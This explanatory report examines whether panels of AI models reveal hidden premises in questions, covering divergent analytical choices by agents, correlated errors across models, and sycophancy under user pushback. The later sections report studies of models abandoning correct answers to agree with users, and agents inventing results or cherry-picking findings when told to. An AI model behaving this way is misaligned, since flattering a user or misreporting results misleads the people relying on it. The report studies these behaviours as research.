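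Sometimes several forks matter in combination. In an efficient market, past price changes shouldn't predict the next one, so many agents measured autocorrelation, which is zero when successive price changes are unrelated. If autocorrelation goes from −0.05 to −0.10, its signed value falls but its absolute value rises. Among the agents that used autocorrelation, the median trend was +1.6% a year for those that took absolute values and −0.6% for those that kept the sign. These agents also differed on whether to measure price changes over one minute or five. The two choices divided them into four groups, each with an interquartile range between 0.02 and 0.34. Yet across all 150 agents, no fork on its own explained more than 17% of the variance. The question was missing several premises, and the effect of each looked small until the others were held fixed.

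Forks can also overlap. For price impact, which is how far trading moves the price, the choice of measure explained 62% of the variance, the weighting of trades 48%, and the use of logarithms 36%. These figures add up to 146% because agents that shared one choice tended to share others, so the same disagreement counts towards more than one fork. To find out which choice matters, someone has to change one and keep the others fixed.

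In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent reproduce findings from 20 papers based on a US cancer registry, then rerun the analyses with one choice changed at a time. Of the 579 findings it fully reproduced, the agent flagged 55 (9.5%) as depending heavily on some choice. Experts reviewed ten of the flagged cases. In nine, they judged that the agent had not shown that a defensible alternative would meaningfully change the conclusion, and the tenth needed further review. Ten cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but they suggest that a subject expert should check a flagged choice before anyone calls it the missing assumption.

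### Different models, different habits

Whether a panel reveals a fork depends on which models are in it. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation. All 50 Opus agents instead used the variance ratio, which compares price movements over longer and shorter intervals. To measure volume, the Sonnet agents split evenly between dollars and shares, while 80% of the Opus agents chose dollars.

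Gao and Xiao also gave the first-round task to 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, and 34 of them counted shares. The interquartile range for volume was 1.7, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. The one Codex agent that used dollars found growth of 5.8% a year, close to the Claude agents' figure. The two companies' agents had the same median for the quoted spread, which the question had defined, at −6.2% a year.

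Suppose each agent in a small panel chooses between dollars and shares with the frequencies just given.

| Panel of three | Chance of a split between dollars and shares |
|---|---|
| Three OpenAI agents | 8% |
| Three Opus agents | 48% |
| Three Sonnet agents | 75% |
| One of each | 89% |

A user with three OpenAI agents would therefore nearly always see only share counts and have no reason to consider dollars. The mixed panel does best, though three runs of Sonnet alone do almost as well because Sonnet's choice of measure varied between runs. Rerunning a single model wouldn't help with market efficiency, where 50 runs of Opus never produced an autocorrelation. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may make different choices.

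The OpenAI result also shows a weakness of the interquartile range, which ignores the top and bottom quarters of the estimates. The one agent that used dollars was the most informative of the 35, but when fewer than a quarter of the agents take the second reading, they may hardly affect the range. The interquartile range is therefore a good summary of typical disagreement but a poor way to detect hidden assumptions.

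### What happened after feedback

In the first of two further rounds of the experiment, two AI reviewers criticized each Claude agent's report in writing, and the agent revised it. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the interquartile range changed by less than 11% on every question. On volume, 41% of the agents moved towards the overall median and 40% moved away from it. The reviewers had raised different points with different agents, so the revisions didn't bring the answers closer together.

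Next, every agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised again. Four of the five used the same measure of price impact. The share of agents using it rose from 56% to 99%, and the interquartile range fell from 10.34 to 2.09. The question was as vague as before, but someone who saw only the final reports would think "price impact" had one obvious meaning.

The top reports disagreed on how to measure volume. Two used dollars, two used shares and one used the number of trades. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Another 17 switched to the number of trades, and only 14 kept their original measure. The interquartile range was still 10.69 after these switches.

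Gao and Xiao call this a near-random reshuffle and attribute it to imitation. Imitation fits the price-impact result well, but the volume figures don't look random. In a random reshuffle, an agent's first choice wouldn't affect its final one. But 68% of the agents that started with shares finished with dollars, while only 4% of those that started with dollars did. Most agents switched measures, perhaps because they took the request for a revision as a request for a visible change. No comparison group revised a second time without seeing the top reports, so some of the switching might have happened anyway.

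Copying a measure can also create a new disagreement. On the market efficiency question, 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio after reading the top reports. Some kept the sign of the ratio's deviation from a random walk and others took the absolute value, and the interquartile range for the question rose from 2.43 to 5.68. First-round answers are therefore better for finding a missing premise, because later answers are weaker evidence of how each agent read the question.

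### Questions with more forks

The volume question mainly left out what to measure. Bertran and colleagues specified this in advance. In their version of the referee study, every agent had to estimate the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. They made nearly 5,000 runs with four models on three datasets, and a separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. The remaining runs still disagreed, because specifying what to measure left the agents to choose how to measure it. For a question about television news and political views, the estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as which other factors to adjust for and how to combine survey years.

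Their agents also had different instructions, and some were told to look for support for the hypothesis. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and most partisan instructions, depending on the dataset. If panel members receive different prompts, their disagreement may come more from the prompts than from the question.

Bertran and colleagues also gave the agents the documented method of one human team from the 2018 referee study and let them depart from it. The new estimates clustered around the team's own result, so the choices the team hadn't documented didn't matter much. A wide spread would have meant that something important was still missing. The same check could work for an ordinary question if the user states every premise they know of, asks again, and looks at what the models still disagree about. So far,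 the only evidence for it comes from one team's analysis.

Recorded choices don't always explain the disagreement. To see whether AI agents make research more uniform, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration question to Claude Code and Codex, 20 runs each. Neither agent settled on a single method, and a Claude Code run produced about 53 estimates, compared with about 18 for a Codex run and 16 for the average team in a human sample. But both agents varied the set of countries less than the human teams did, and Codex's analyses were much more alike than the human ones. Fifteen recorded choices that had been influential in the original study explained only 22% of the variance among the estimates within a Codex run, about 1% for Claude Code and 2% for the human teams.

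These figures aren't directly comparable with the 95% for trading volume, because they concern several estimates from the same run instead of one estimate from each of many agents. Most of the estimates were also statistically indistinguishable from zero, so there was little real difference to explain. Even so, a detailed record of choices may omit the choice that matters, or may contain so many small ones that none stands out.

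The agents' conclusions also depended on an unstated assumption about how much evidence counts as support. About half of the Claude Code runs set a rule in advance, such as requiring at least four of six effects to be negative and significant, but none of the Codex runs did. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best matched the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs reporting support rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, although the estimates hardly changed. Two models can therefore produce similar estimates but give opposite yes-or-no answers to the same question.

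In a separate test, the agents tried to reproduce 72 published figures. Given a description of the method and the published results, but not the original code, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% exactly and Codex matched 39%. With the code, both matched all of them, apart from one inconsistency in the published table. Alizadeh and colleagues looked at the errors and found four choices that neither the paper nor its supplement explained. One was how to treat the value 999,996, which meant "no answer" in the household income data. Runs made these choices differently, so their sample sizes varied by up to about 1,000 people. Before anyone had looked at the results, this variation pointed to the choice of whom to include.

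### What it takes to name the premise

The volume example worked partly because the answers were numbers. A researcher could sort them, see two clusters, and measure how much of the gap each choice explained. But finding the premise also required the code, because both groups reported a percentage change per year, and "+6.1%" and "−4.6%" don't show whether volume was measured in dollars or shares. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, see this record of choices as the main advantage of AI agents over human analysts, whose choices are hard to observe. An ordinary chat reply seldom comes with such a record, though a user can ask each model what it counted.

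With too few runs, many different choices can explain the same disagreement. Suppose that three agents each answer once, one disagrees with the other two, and a researcher has recorded 30 two-way choices for each agent. If the agents made every choice by tossing a coin, each choice would have a one-in-four chance of separating the same agent from the other two, so on average seven or eight of the 30 would match the disagreement by accident. With ten agents divided six to four, the chance that a given choice matches falls to 1 in 512, and an accidental match among the 30 is unlikely. Real agents require more runs than this, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. No number of runs can identify a choice that every agent makes the same way.

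Someone with three short replies can't do this kind of analysis, but may not need to. On the football question, the names of a quarterback and a striker were enough to show that the models had assumed different sports. When the replies don't show what each model assumed, a small panel can suggest several possible premises, and the user has to test each one by stating it in the question and asking again.

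## How independent are separately trained models, and what do they all miss?

If every model in a panel fills in a missing premise the same way, comparing their answers won't reveal the assumption. How often this happens depends on how similar models from different developers are. Researchers have mostly studied this similarity through mistakes, which are easier to score than assumptions, and they find a large overlap. In two recent tests, panels of nine and ten model judges provided about as much information as two to four independent judges would.

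### Programs that fail together

Software engineers met this problem in *N-version programming*, where separate teams of human programmers write the same program from one specification, and the finished system runs every version and takes the majority output. This works if the versions fail on different inputs. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, the majority will be wrong on about three inputs in a million.

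*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. In a million further tests, six programs never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight of the 27 failed. This may be because some parts of the problem were harder than others. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts had been the most trouble, the students gave very similar answers.

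*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on about 115 inputs if they had failed independently. Most of the failing programs had made the same geometric mistake. The specification asked whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs measured the circle that passes through all three. If the points are nearly in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that covers them.

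That was an ordinary error, because the specification was clear about the circle. A smaller group of failures came from a gap in the specification. It didn't define which of two equivalent ways of measuring an angle to use, and the two gave different results when the angle was extremely close to a threshold. The programs could therefore share a mistake whether or not a hidden assumption caused it.

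Voting still helped, because it removes a mistake that only one program in a group of three makes. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, and at least one group in twenty failed exactly 419 times.

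Unclear specifications can't be the only cause of shared failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems, chosen partly because each had a precise specification and one correct behaviour. Voting among three programs gained only 43% of the reliability that independent failures would have allowed. When the programs all came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%.

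### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on a public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options per question, models that err at random would agree a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

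The chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, which is seldom true. A plausible wrong answer leads many people to make the same mistake independently, and it would do the same to unrelated models. Some of the agreement above chance may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share.

The pattern across models is harder to explain that way. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors. On the first leaderboard, their regression predicts about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies. The prediction rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, while coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company or a basic design mattered more than accuracy did.

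Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. According to Kim and colleagues, this measure accounts for each model's accuracy and uses the probabilities a model gives to every option, not only its final choice. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports that Goel's team also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble its own.

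Nobody has established why the errors overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests three likely causes: developers train on much of the same public text, they use human feedback that may reward similar habits, and nearly all of them use the transformer architecture. The evidence on feedback is mixed. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) further trained three small models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for post-training. The average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. GRPO alone doesn't seem to make errors more alike, although the experiment was far smaller than a developer's full post-training.

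Leading models' errors may be correlated partly because the models are accurate. As models improve, they stop making careless and idiosyncratic mistakes, and the questions they still get wrong are the ones that are hard for all of them. Hossain and colleagues tried to control for difficulty and found that the correlation between leading models' errors hardly changed. But they judged difficulty by how weaker models did, which may be a poor measure of what is hard for strong ones. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share errors, because they would all give the right answer and all be marked wrong.

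Models from different companies aren't necessarily trained separately either. On the first leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

### The effective number of models

The *effective number of models* is the number of models with independent errors that would carry as much information as the actual panel. Suppose each of *k* models has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is *r*. The variance of the panel's average error is

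σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

With *n* independent models it would be σ²/n. Setting these equal gives

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

The effective number of models equals the actual number when their correlation, *r*, is 0, and falls to one when *r* is 1. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two independent models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted a label as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between errors was 0.391, so the effective number was

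9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 ≈ 2.18.

Five of the nine models were already equivalent to 1.96 independent models on average. The panel's majority label was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of these pairs, all nine chose the same wrong label.

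Some of these errors may reflect hidden assumptions. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that had divided the human annotators, and the models tended to label pairs as contradictions when most people didn't. "A man is asleep" and "A man is running" contradict each other only if they describe the same man at the same time. If all nine models assumed that they did, they would agree with one another and differ from people who didn't, so their shared assumption would look like a shared error in the data. Kohli didn't test this explanation.

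The effective number varies a lot between studies. Hossain and colleagues asked models which of two replies was better. Their main panel had ten judges (five small models with two prompts each). The average correlation was 0.21. They also tested a panel of three leading models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Spiro asked three older models to estimate the probabilities of 568 real events, such as something happening before a given date.

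| Panel | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | Comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ten judges | Comparing replies | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | Comparing replies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Spiro, three models | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |

(The last effective number comes from putting Spiro's correlation into the formula.)

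A panel can be very accurate and still add little to its best member, so these figures don't rank the panels by quality. The three leading models had the second-lowest effective number but were right 92% of the time on average, while the ten judges were right only 63% of the time.

The forecasting correlation of 0.77 also isn't comparable with the others in the table, because it measures something different. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two forecasters both give a 30% chance to an event that then happens, both are 70 points too low, even if 30% was the best possible forecast. Because every forecaster faces the same outcomes, luck alone makes their errors correlate. Luck doesn't explain the whole correlation, since human forecasters on the same platform did much better and all three models overestimated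 how often events would happen. But 0.77 is probably too high as a measure of shared mistakes.

The effective number of independent models in a panel varies with the questions, so a user can't apply one figure to every topic. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones on three sets of language questions, and the ten judges were equivalent to 2.9 to 3.5 on three sets of replies.

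### When the whole panel assumes the same thing

Correlation makes a panel less likely to reveal a missing premise. Suppose a question has two readings, each of three models takes the popular one with probability *p*, and the correlation between their choices is *r*. Any two of them differ with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). When the three don't all agree, exactly two of the three possible pairs differ, so the chance of a split is

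3p(1 − p)(1 − r).

If each model takes a particular reading 95% of the time and the models choose independently, the panel splits on about one attempt in seven, as before. If their choices have a correlation of 0.5, it splits on only one in 14. Researchers measured that correlation for errors, and the correlation between readings could be higher or lower.

Shared errors also make panels split less often on complete questions, which partly compensates. In the earlier invented example, a panel split on 70% of questions with a hidden premise and on 27% of complete ones. If correlation halves both rates, a split still raises the probability of a hidden premise from 20% to 39%, the same as before, but agreement lowers it only to 16% rather than 9%.

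Agreement can also be on a wrong answer. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derives a formula for how often this should happen. It uses the models' average accuracy *a*, the correlation *r* between their errors, and a shared-error rate *s*, which is the chance that a model that is wrong gives the one wrong answer that other models also tend to give. For *k* models, the chance that all of them give that same wrong answer is

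sᵏ × ∏ [(1 − a)c + j]/(c + j), for j = 0 to k − 1, where c = 1/r − 1.

The product is the chance that all *k* models are wrong. The factor sᵏ is the chance that they all give the popular wrong answer, given that they are all wrong.

Take four models with an accuracy of 0.7 and a shared-error rate of 0.6. If their errors are independent, all four are wrong with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Multiplying by 0.6⁴, which is about 0.13, gives a 0.1% chance of a unanimous wrong answer. If the correlation is 0.5, then *c* is 1 and the product becomes

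0.3/1 × 1.3/2 × 2.3/3 × 3.3/4 ≈ 0.123.

Multiplying by 0.13 again gives about 1.6%. The models' accuracy hasn't changed, but they are unanimously wrong about 15 times as often.

Liu compared the formula with the answers of four models from different developers. The models almost never agreed on a wrong answer in competition mathematics, but they agreed on one for 3% of questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The formula fits less well when a question has several popular wrong answers. On a broad test with ten options per question, it predicted unanimous errors on 41% of questions, but the actual figure was 14%. After Liu measured how common each popular wrong answer was, the prediction fell to 15.5%.

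Liu read all six GPQA errors, out of 198 questions. In two, the models were right but the automatic marking had rejected the format of their answer. In each of the other four, every model had used the same convention or shortcut. One question asked for an enthalpy of formation, the heat involved in forming a compound. All four models answered 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the reference answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram, the same quantity in another unit.

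Liu counts this as a shared error. Unless the question asked for a figure per gram, "shared assumption" is a better term, because the models' answer is correct for the unit they used. Chemists usually give such values per mole, and all four models followed that convention without saying so. Adding a fifth model that followed it too wouldn't have revealed the assumption, and nothing in the four answers suggested that another unit was possible.

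Agreement also hid a choice when all 50 of Gao and Xiao's Claude Opus agents picked the same measure of market efficiency, and it hid a rule violation when all five OpenAI models refused to write the one-sided essay against vaccines. In both cases the models came from one developer, and a model from another developer might have disagreed. In the enthalpy case, however, models from four developers still agreed.

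### Shared taste in open-ended answers

Many questions have no correct answer, so error rates can't show how alike models are in answering them. Someone who asks for a slogan, a summary or a gift idea says almost nothing about what would make it good. As Kohli describes it, the "artificial hivemind" that Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 is that such requests get strikingly similar answers, both from the same model and from different ones.

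*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) shows how large the effect can be by comparing models with people. The researchers used 120 web documents from Glasp, the highlighting service they work for. Readers had marked passages for their own purposes, usually without seeing anyone else's marks. The researchers then asked 18 models to rank the sentences in the same documents by importance.

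In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model picks 14. Two readers share about four picks, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 share almost nine. Much of this overlap occurs because both people and models favour sentences of certain lengths and in certain positions. Nakayashiki and Watanabe calculated how much overlap those preferences would produce and subtracted it, which left 0.6 shared sentences for two readers and 2.8 for the two models.

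GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 are unusually similar. Their remaining agreement was five times the level for two readers, compared with 2.3 times for the median pair of models. The smallest models agreed with each other no more than people did. Agreement was much higher between models from 2026 than between models from 2024, so older measurements may understate how similar current models are.

Every model in the comparison received the same instruction, but nobody told the readers what to look for. One reader may have been collecting quotations and another checking a fact, so they differed partly because they had different goals. This imbalance is useful for finding hidden assumptions, because the question "Which sentences are important?" leaves out what they are important for. Each reader chose sentences for their own purpose, while the models' choices seem to reflect much the same purpose. Someone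 who consulted only a panel of models would therefore see a fairly standard answer and miss what a group of readers would show, which is that the answer depends on who is asking.

Using models from different developers may add little independence. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other almost as closely as two attempts by GPT-5.4 did.

### Does a second developer help?

A panel of models from different developers can still be better than one model asked repeatedly. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of different sizes from one family, and 0.47 between models from different families. On 30 difficult competition problems, the majority answer from four different models, each asked once, was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the majority answer from 32 attempts by one model.

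Part of that gain could come from adding better models, so Liu also compared panels whose members were equally accurate on average. On the same 30 problems, using different models still raised accuracy by 13 to 17 percentage points. On another competition and on GPQA, the change was between −1 and +4 points. Adding a second developer's models helps, but how much depends heavily on the subject, and the largest gains were measured on only 30 problems. Nogueira and colleagues also found that voting helped more when the programs came from different models.

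Other researchers have found that using models from different developers or families adds little independence. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average error correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Pavlíček and colleagues built a fact-checking system in which one model audits evidence that other models propose. Choosing an auditor from another family did not make its decisions more reliable or more independent of a separate judge. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports an exploratory check in which GPT and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

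A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, helps to explain how lower correlation can make so little difference. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, they both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15% of false claims, the figure falls to 6.8%. A modest improvement in accuracy can therefore reduce shared errors more than a modest increase in diversity.

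Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in data from 15 models. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models were all open-weight, and the probes don't measure the models' written answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial chatbots.

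These findings conflict less than they seem to. Liu measured how often a majority was right, while Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models made the same mistake. A majority vote among four models can become more accurate when one pair disagrees, even if another pair still shares most of its errors. Shared mistakes matter more for finding hidden assumptions, because models that make the same mistake show no disagreement that would reveal it.

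### How to choose a panel

Measuring how much models' errors overlap is better than inferring it from their developers' names. The user gives each candidate model the same set of questions with trusted answers, on the subject the panel will handle, and counts how often both models in each pair get the same question wrong.

Suppose models A, B and C each miss 30 of 300 questions. If two models' errors are independent, they should have about 30 × 30/300 = 3 misses in common. If A and B share 15 misses and A and C share six, the correlation between errors is about 0.44 for A and B and 0.11 for A and C. A and B are then equivalent to about 1.4 independent models, and A and C to 1.8, so C is the better partner for A even if B comes from a less closely related company.

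Liu estimates that a few hundred labelled questions are enough, but that may be optimistic for very accurate models, which make few errors to compare. Hossain and colleagues tested their three leading models on 400 pairs of replies, and the 95% interval for the correlation still ran from 0.42 to 0.68.

A user without trusted answers can at least look for contradictions that models share. Gorbett and colleagues give models two claims of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The method gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, because two models that accept the false claim and reject the true one look consistent. It would also miss the enthalpy case, where the models consistently used the same unit.

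Mixing strong and weak models can increase the effective number of independent models. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, this number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On one set of replies, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On the other set, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three.

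The effective number is therefore a poor target by itself. Adding a model that guesses at random would raise it, because that model's errors are unrelated to the other models' errors, but the resulting disagreements would be meaningless. The best panel for finding hidden assumptions has models that are each reliable on complete questions but differ in how they fill in what incomplete questions leave out.

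A user can test for this by asking a panel each question twice, once with a premise missing and once with it stated. A good panel splits often on the first version and rarely on the second. Suppose one panel splits on 60% of the incomplete versions and 20% of the complete ones, while another splits on 80% and 50%. If one question in five has a hidden premise, a split in the first panel raises the probability of one to 43%, while a split in the second raises it to only 29%. The second panel misses fewer premises, so it may still suit someone for whom missing an assumption is much worse than making an unnecessary check.

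## Does user pushback clarify the question or only make the models agree?

When the models disagree, a user may object to one of the answers or tell the models which one seems right, because this is quicker than looking for the missing premise. The models will often then agree. Pushback sometimes leads a model to find a real mistake, but it can also produce *false convergence*, in which the models agree because they deferred to the user and the premise stays unstated.

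### Why models move towards the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to move towards what the user appears to believe or want. The usual explanation is that developers train models on human approval. Post-training often relies on a *preference model*, a second model that predicts which of two replies human raters would choose. If raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree.

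Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this incentive in Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies using 23 features, then calculated how well each feature predicted the raters' choice. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, but no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies. When the team optimized replies for the preference model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

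Newer research traces much of the behaviour to the training stages before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their later level. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

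Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found two behaviours with different origins. Models that have only been pretrained already lean towards an answer that someone in the prompt endorses, and they give a professor's word more weight than an unreliable stranger's. But they mostly keep their answer if the user objects without giving a reason. Post-trained models drop their answer under such objections more often, starting with the stage that uses example conversations.

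Yang and colleagues' pretrained models gave up many more correct answers, 59–78% of them. The rebuttals used against them included arguments and citations as well as plain contradiction, which may explain the difference. Human approval is therefore a plausible cause of sycophancy, but not the only one. Changing only the preference data would probably leave much of the sycophancy in place.

### What happens after "Are you sure?"

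Sharma and colleagues challenged five assistants with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Laban and colleagues' FlipFlop experiment (*Are You Sure?*, 2023) used challenges ranging from a plain "Are you sure?" to an objection from a user who claimed a PhD in linguistics. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), challenges without a reason changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks.

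Those models are now obsolete, and early studies focused more on the correct answers that models abandoned than on the mistakes they fixed. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) counted both. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, received the same objection as in Sharma's test, and wrote a reply before choosing again. The results depended heavily on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the reply could contain.

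| Model and question set | Reply limit | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

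(The percentages are shares of the answers that were right or wrong to begin with. The first and last changes in accuracy could be due to chance.)

With room to reason, the Qwen models fixed over 40% of their mistakes, although the user had told them nothing new. Whether this raises accuracy depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If a model has accuracy *a*, loses a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

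(1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive only when *a* is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3 4B on MMLU, this threshold is 0.432/(0.432 + 0.136), or about 76%, and the model's accuracy was 66%, so the challenge helped. A model with the same two rates that started at 90% would lose about eight points. "Are you sure?" is therefore riskier when the first answer is probably right.

Current commercial models differ in which kinds of pushback change their answers. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models and subtracted the changes that also occurred in control conversations without pushback. On short moral dilemmas, an opposing opinion from the user made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often, while mild doubt about its answer added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the doubt 22. Across ten of the models, the ranking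 by response to opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking by response to doubt, so a single sycophancy score can't show which models on a panel will change their answers after a particular message.

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could check who was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both changed their answers often, but only Sonnet's changes usually indicated that it had checked the calculation. Without pushback, Sonnet showed its working in 15% of replies. Under most of the politely worded pushback, this rose to 70–91%, and 85–94% of the replies with working ended with the correct answer. Haiku mostly switched without redoing the calculation, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

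Longer conversations give users more chances to pressure a model into agreeing. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user send five messages to each of eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On average, the models gave in to pressure without new evidence in 33% of the scenarios that tested for sycophancy (range 14–46%), and 94% of these failures came after the first reply. Sycophancy is probably less common in everyday use, because the team wrote two versions of each scenario and favoured the one that another model had failed.

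### Bad reasons and good ones

Pushback usually has more effect when it names another answer. In Yao and colleagues' tests of post-trained models with 7–8 billion parameters, replying "I think the answer is X" overturned 61–100% of correct answers. For most of these models, how strongly they had favoured their first answer made little difference.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, took two models that disagreed and presented one model's reasoning to the other as the user's objection. Detailed reasoning was more persuasive than a bare answer, even when it led to a wrong conclusion. Models also accepted the same argument more often as a user's follow-up than when they compared the two answers side by side. Someone who pastes one model's argument into another's chat as an objection therefore gives that argument an unfair advantage.

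The strongest models resist false reasons better than these results suggest. In SycEval, a 2025 test of mathematical and medical questions, about 58% of answers changed under rebuttal, mostly from wrong to right, according to *PARROT* (2025). Pulipaka and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Luna, using a rebuttal that combined a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation. In 400 exchanges, they counted 21 changes from wrong to right and 19 from right to wrong. The model that graded the answers made some of these 40 changes appear in error, since the team found 11 cases in which Luna had kept a correct answer. An older grader counted 93 changes in the same replies, so poor grading may account for much of some earlier figures.

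Resistance to pushback still varies widely between models. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student wrongly disputes a correct solution to an engineering problem. Gemini 4 Argon stood by the solution 98.5% of the time and GLM-5.3 Flash 46.5% of the time. Part of that gap reflects ability, because some models couldn't solve the problems themselves.

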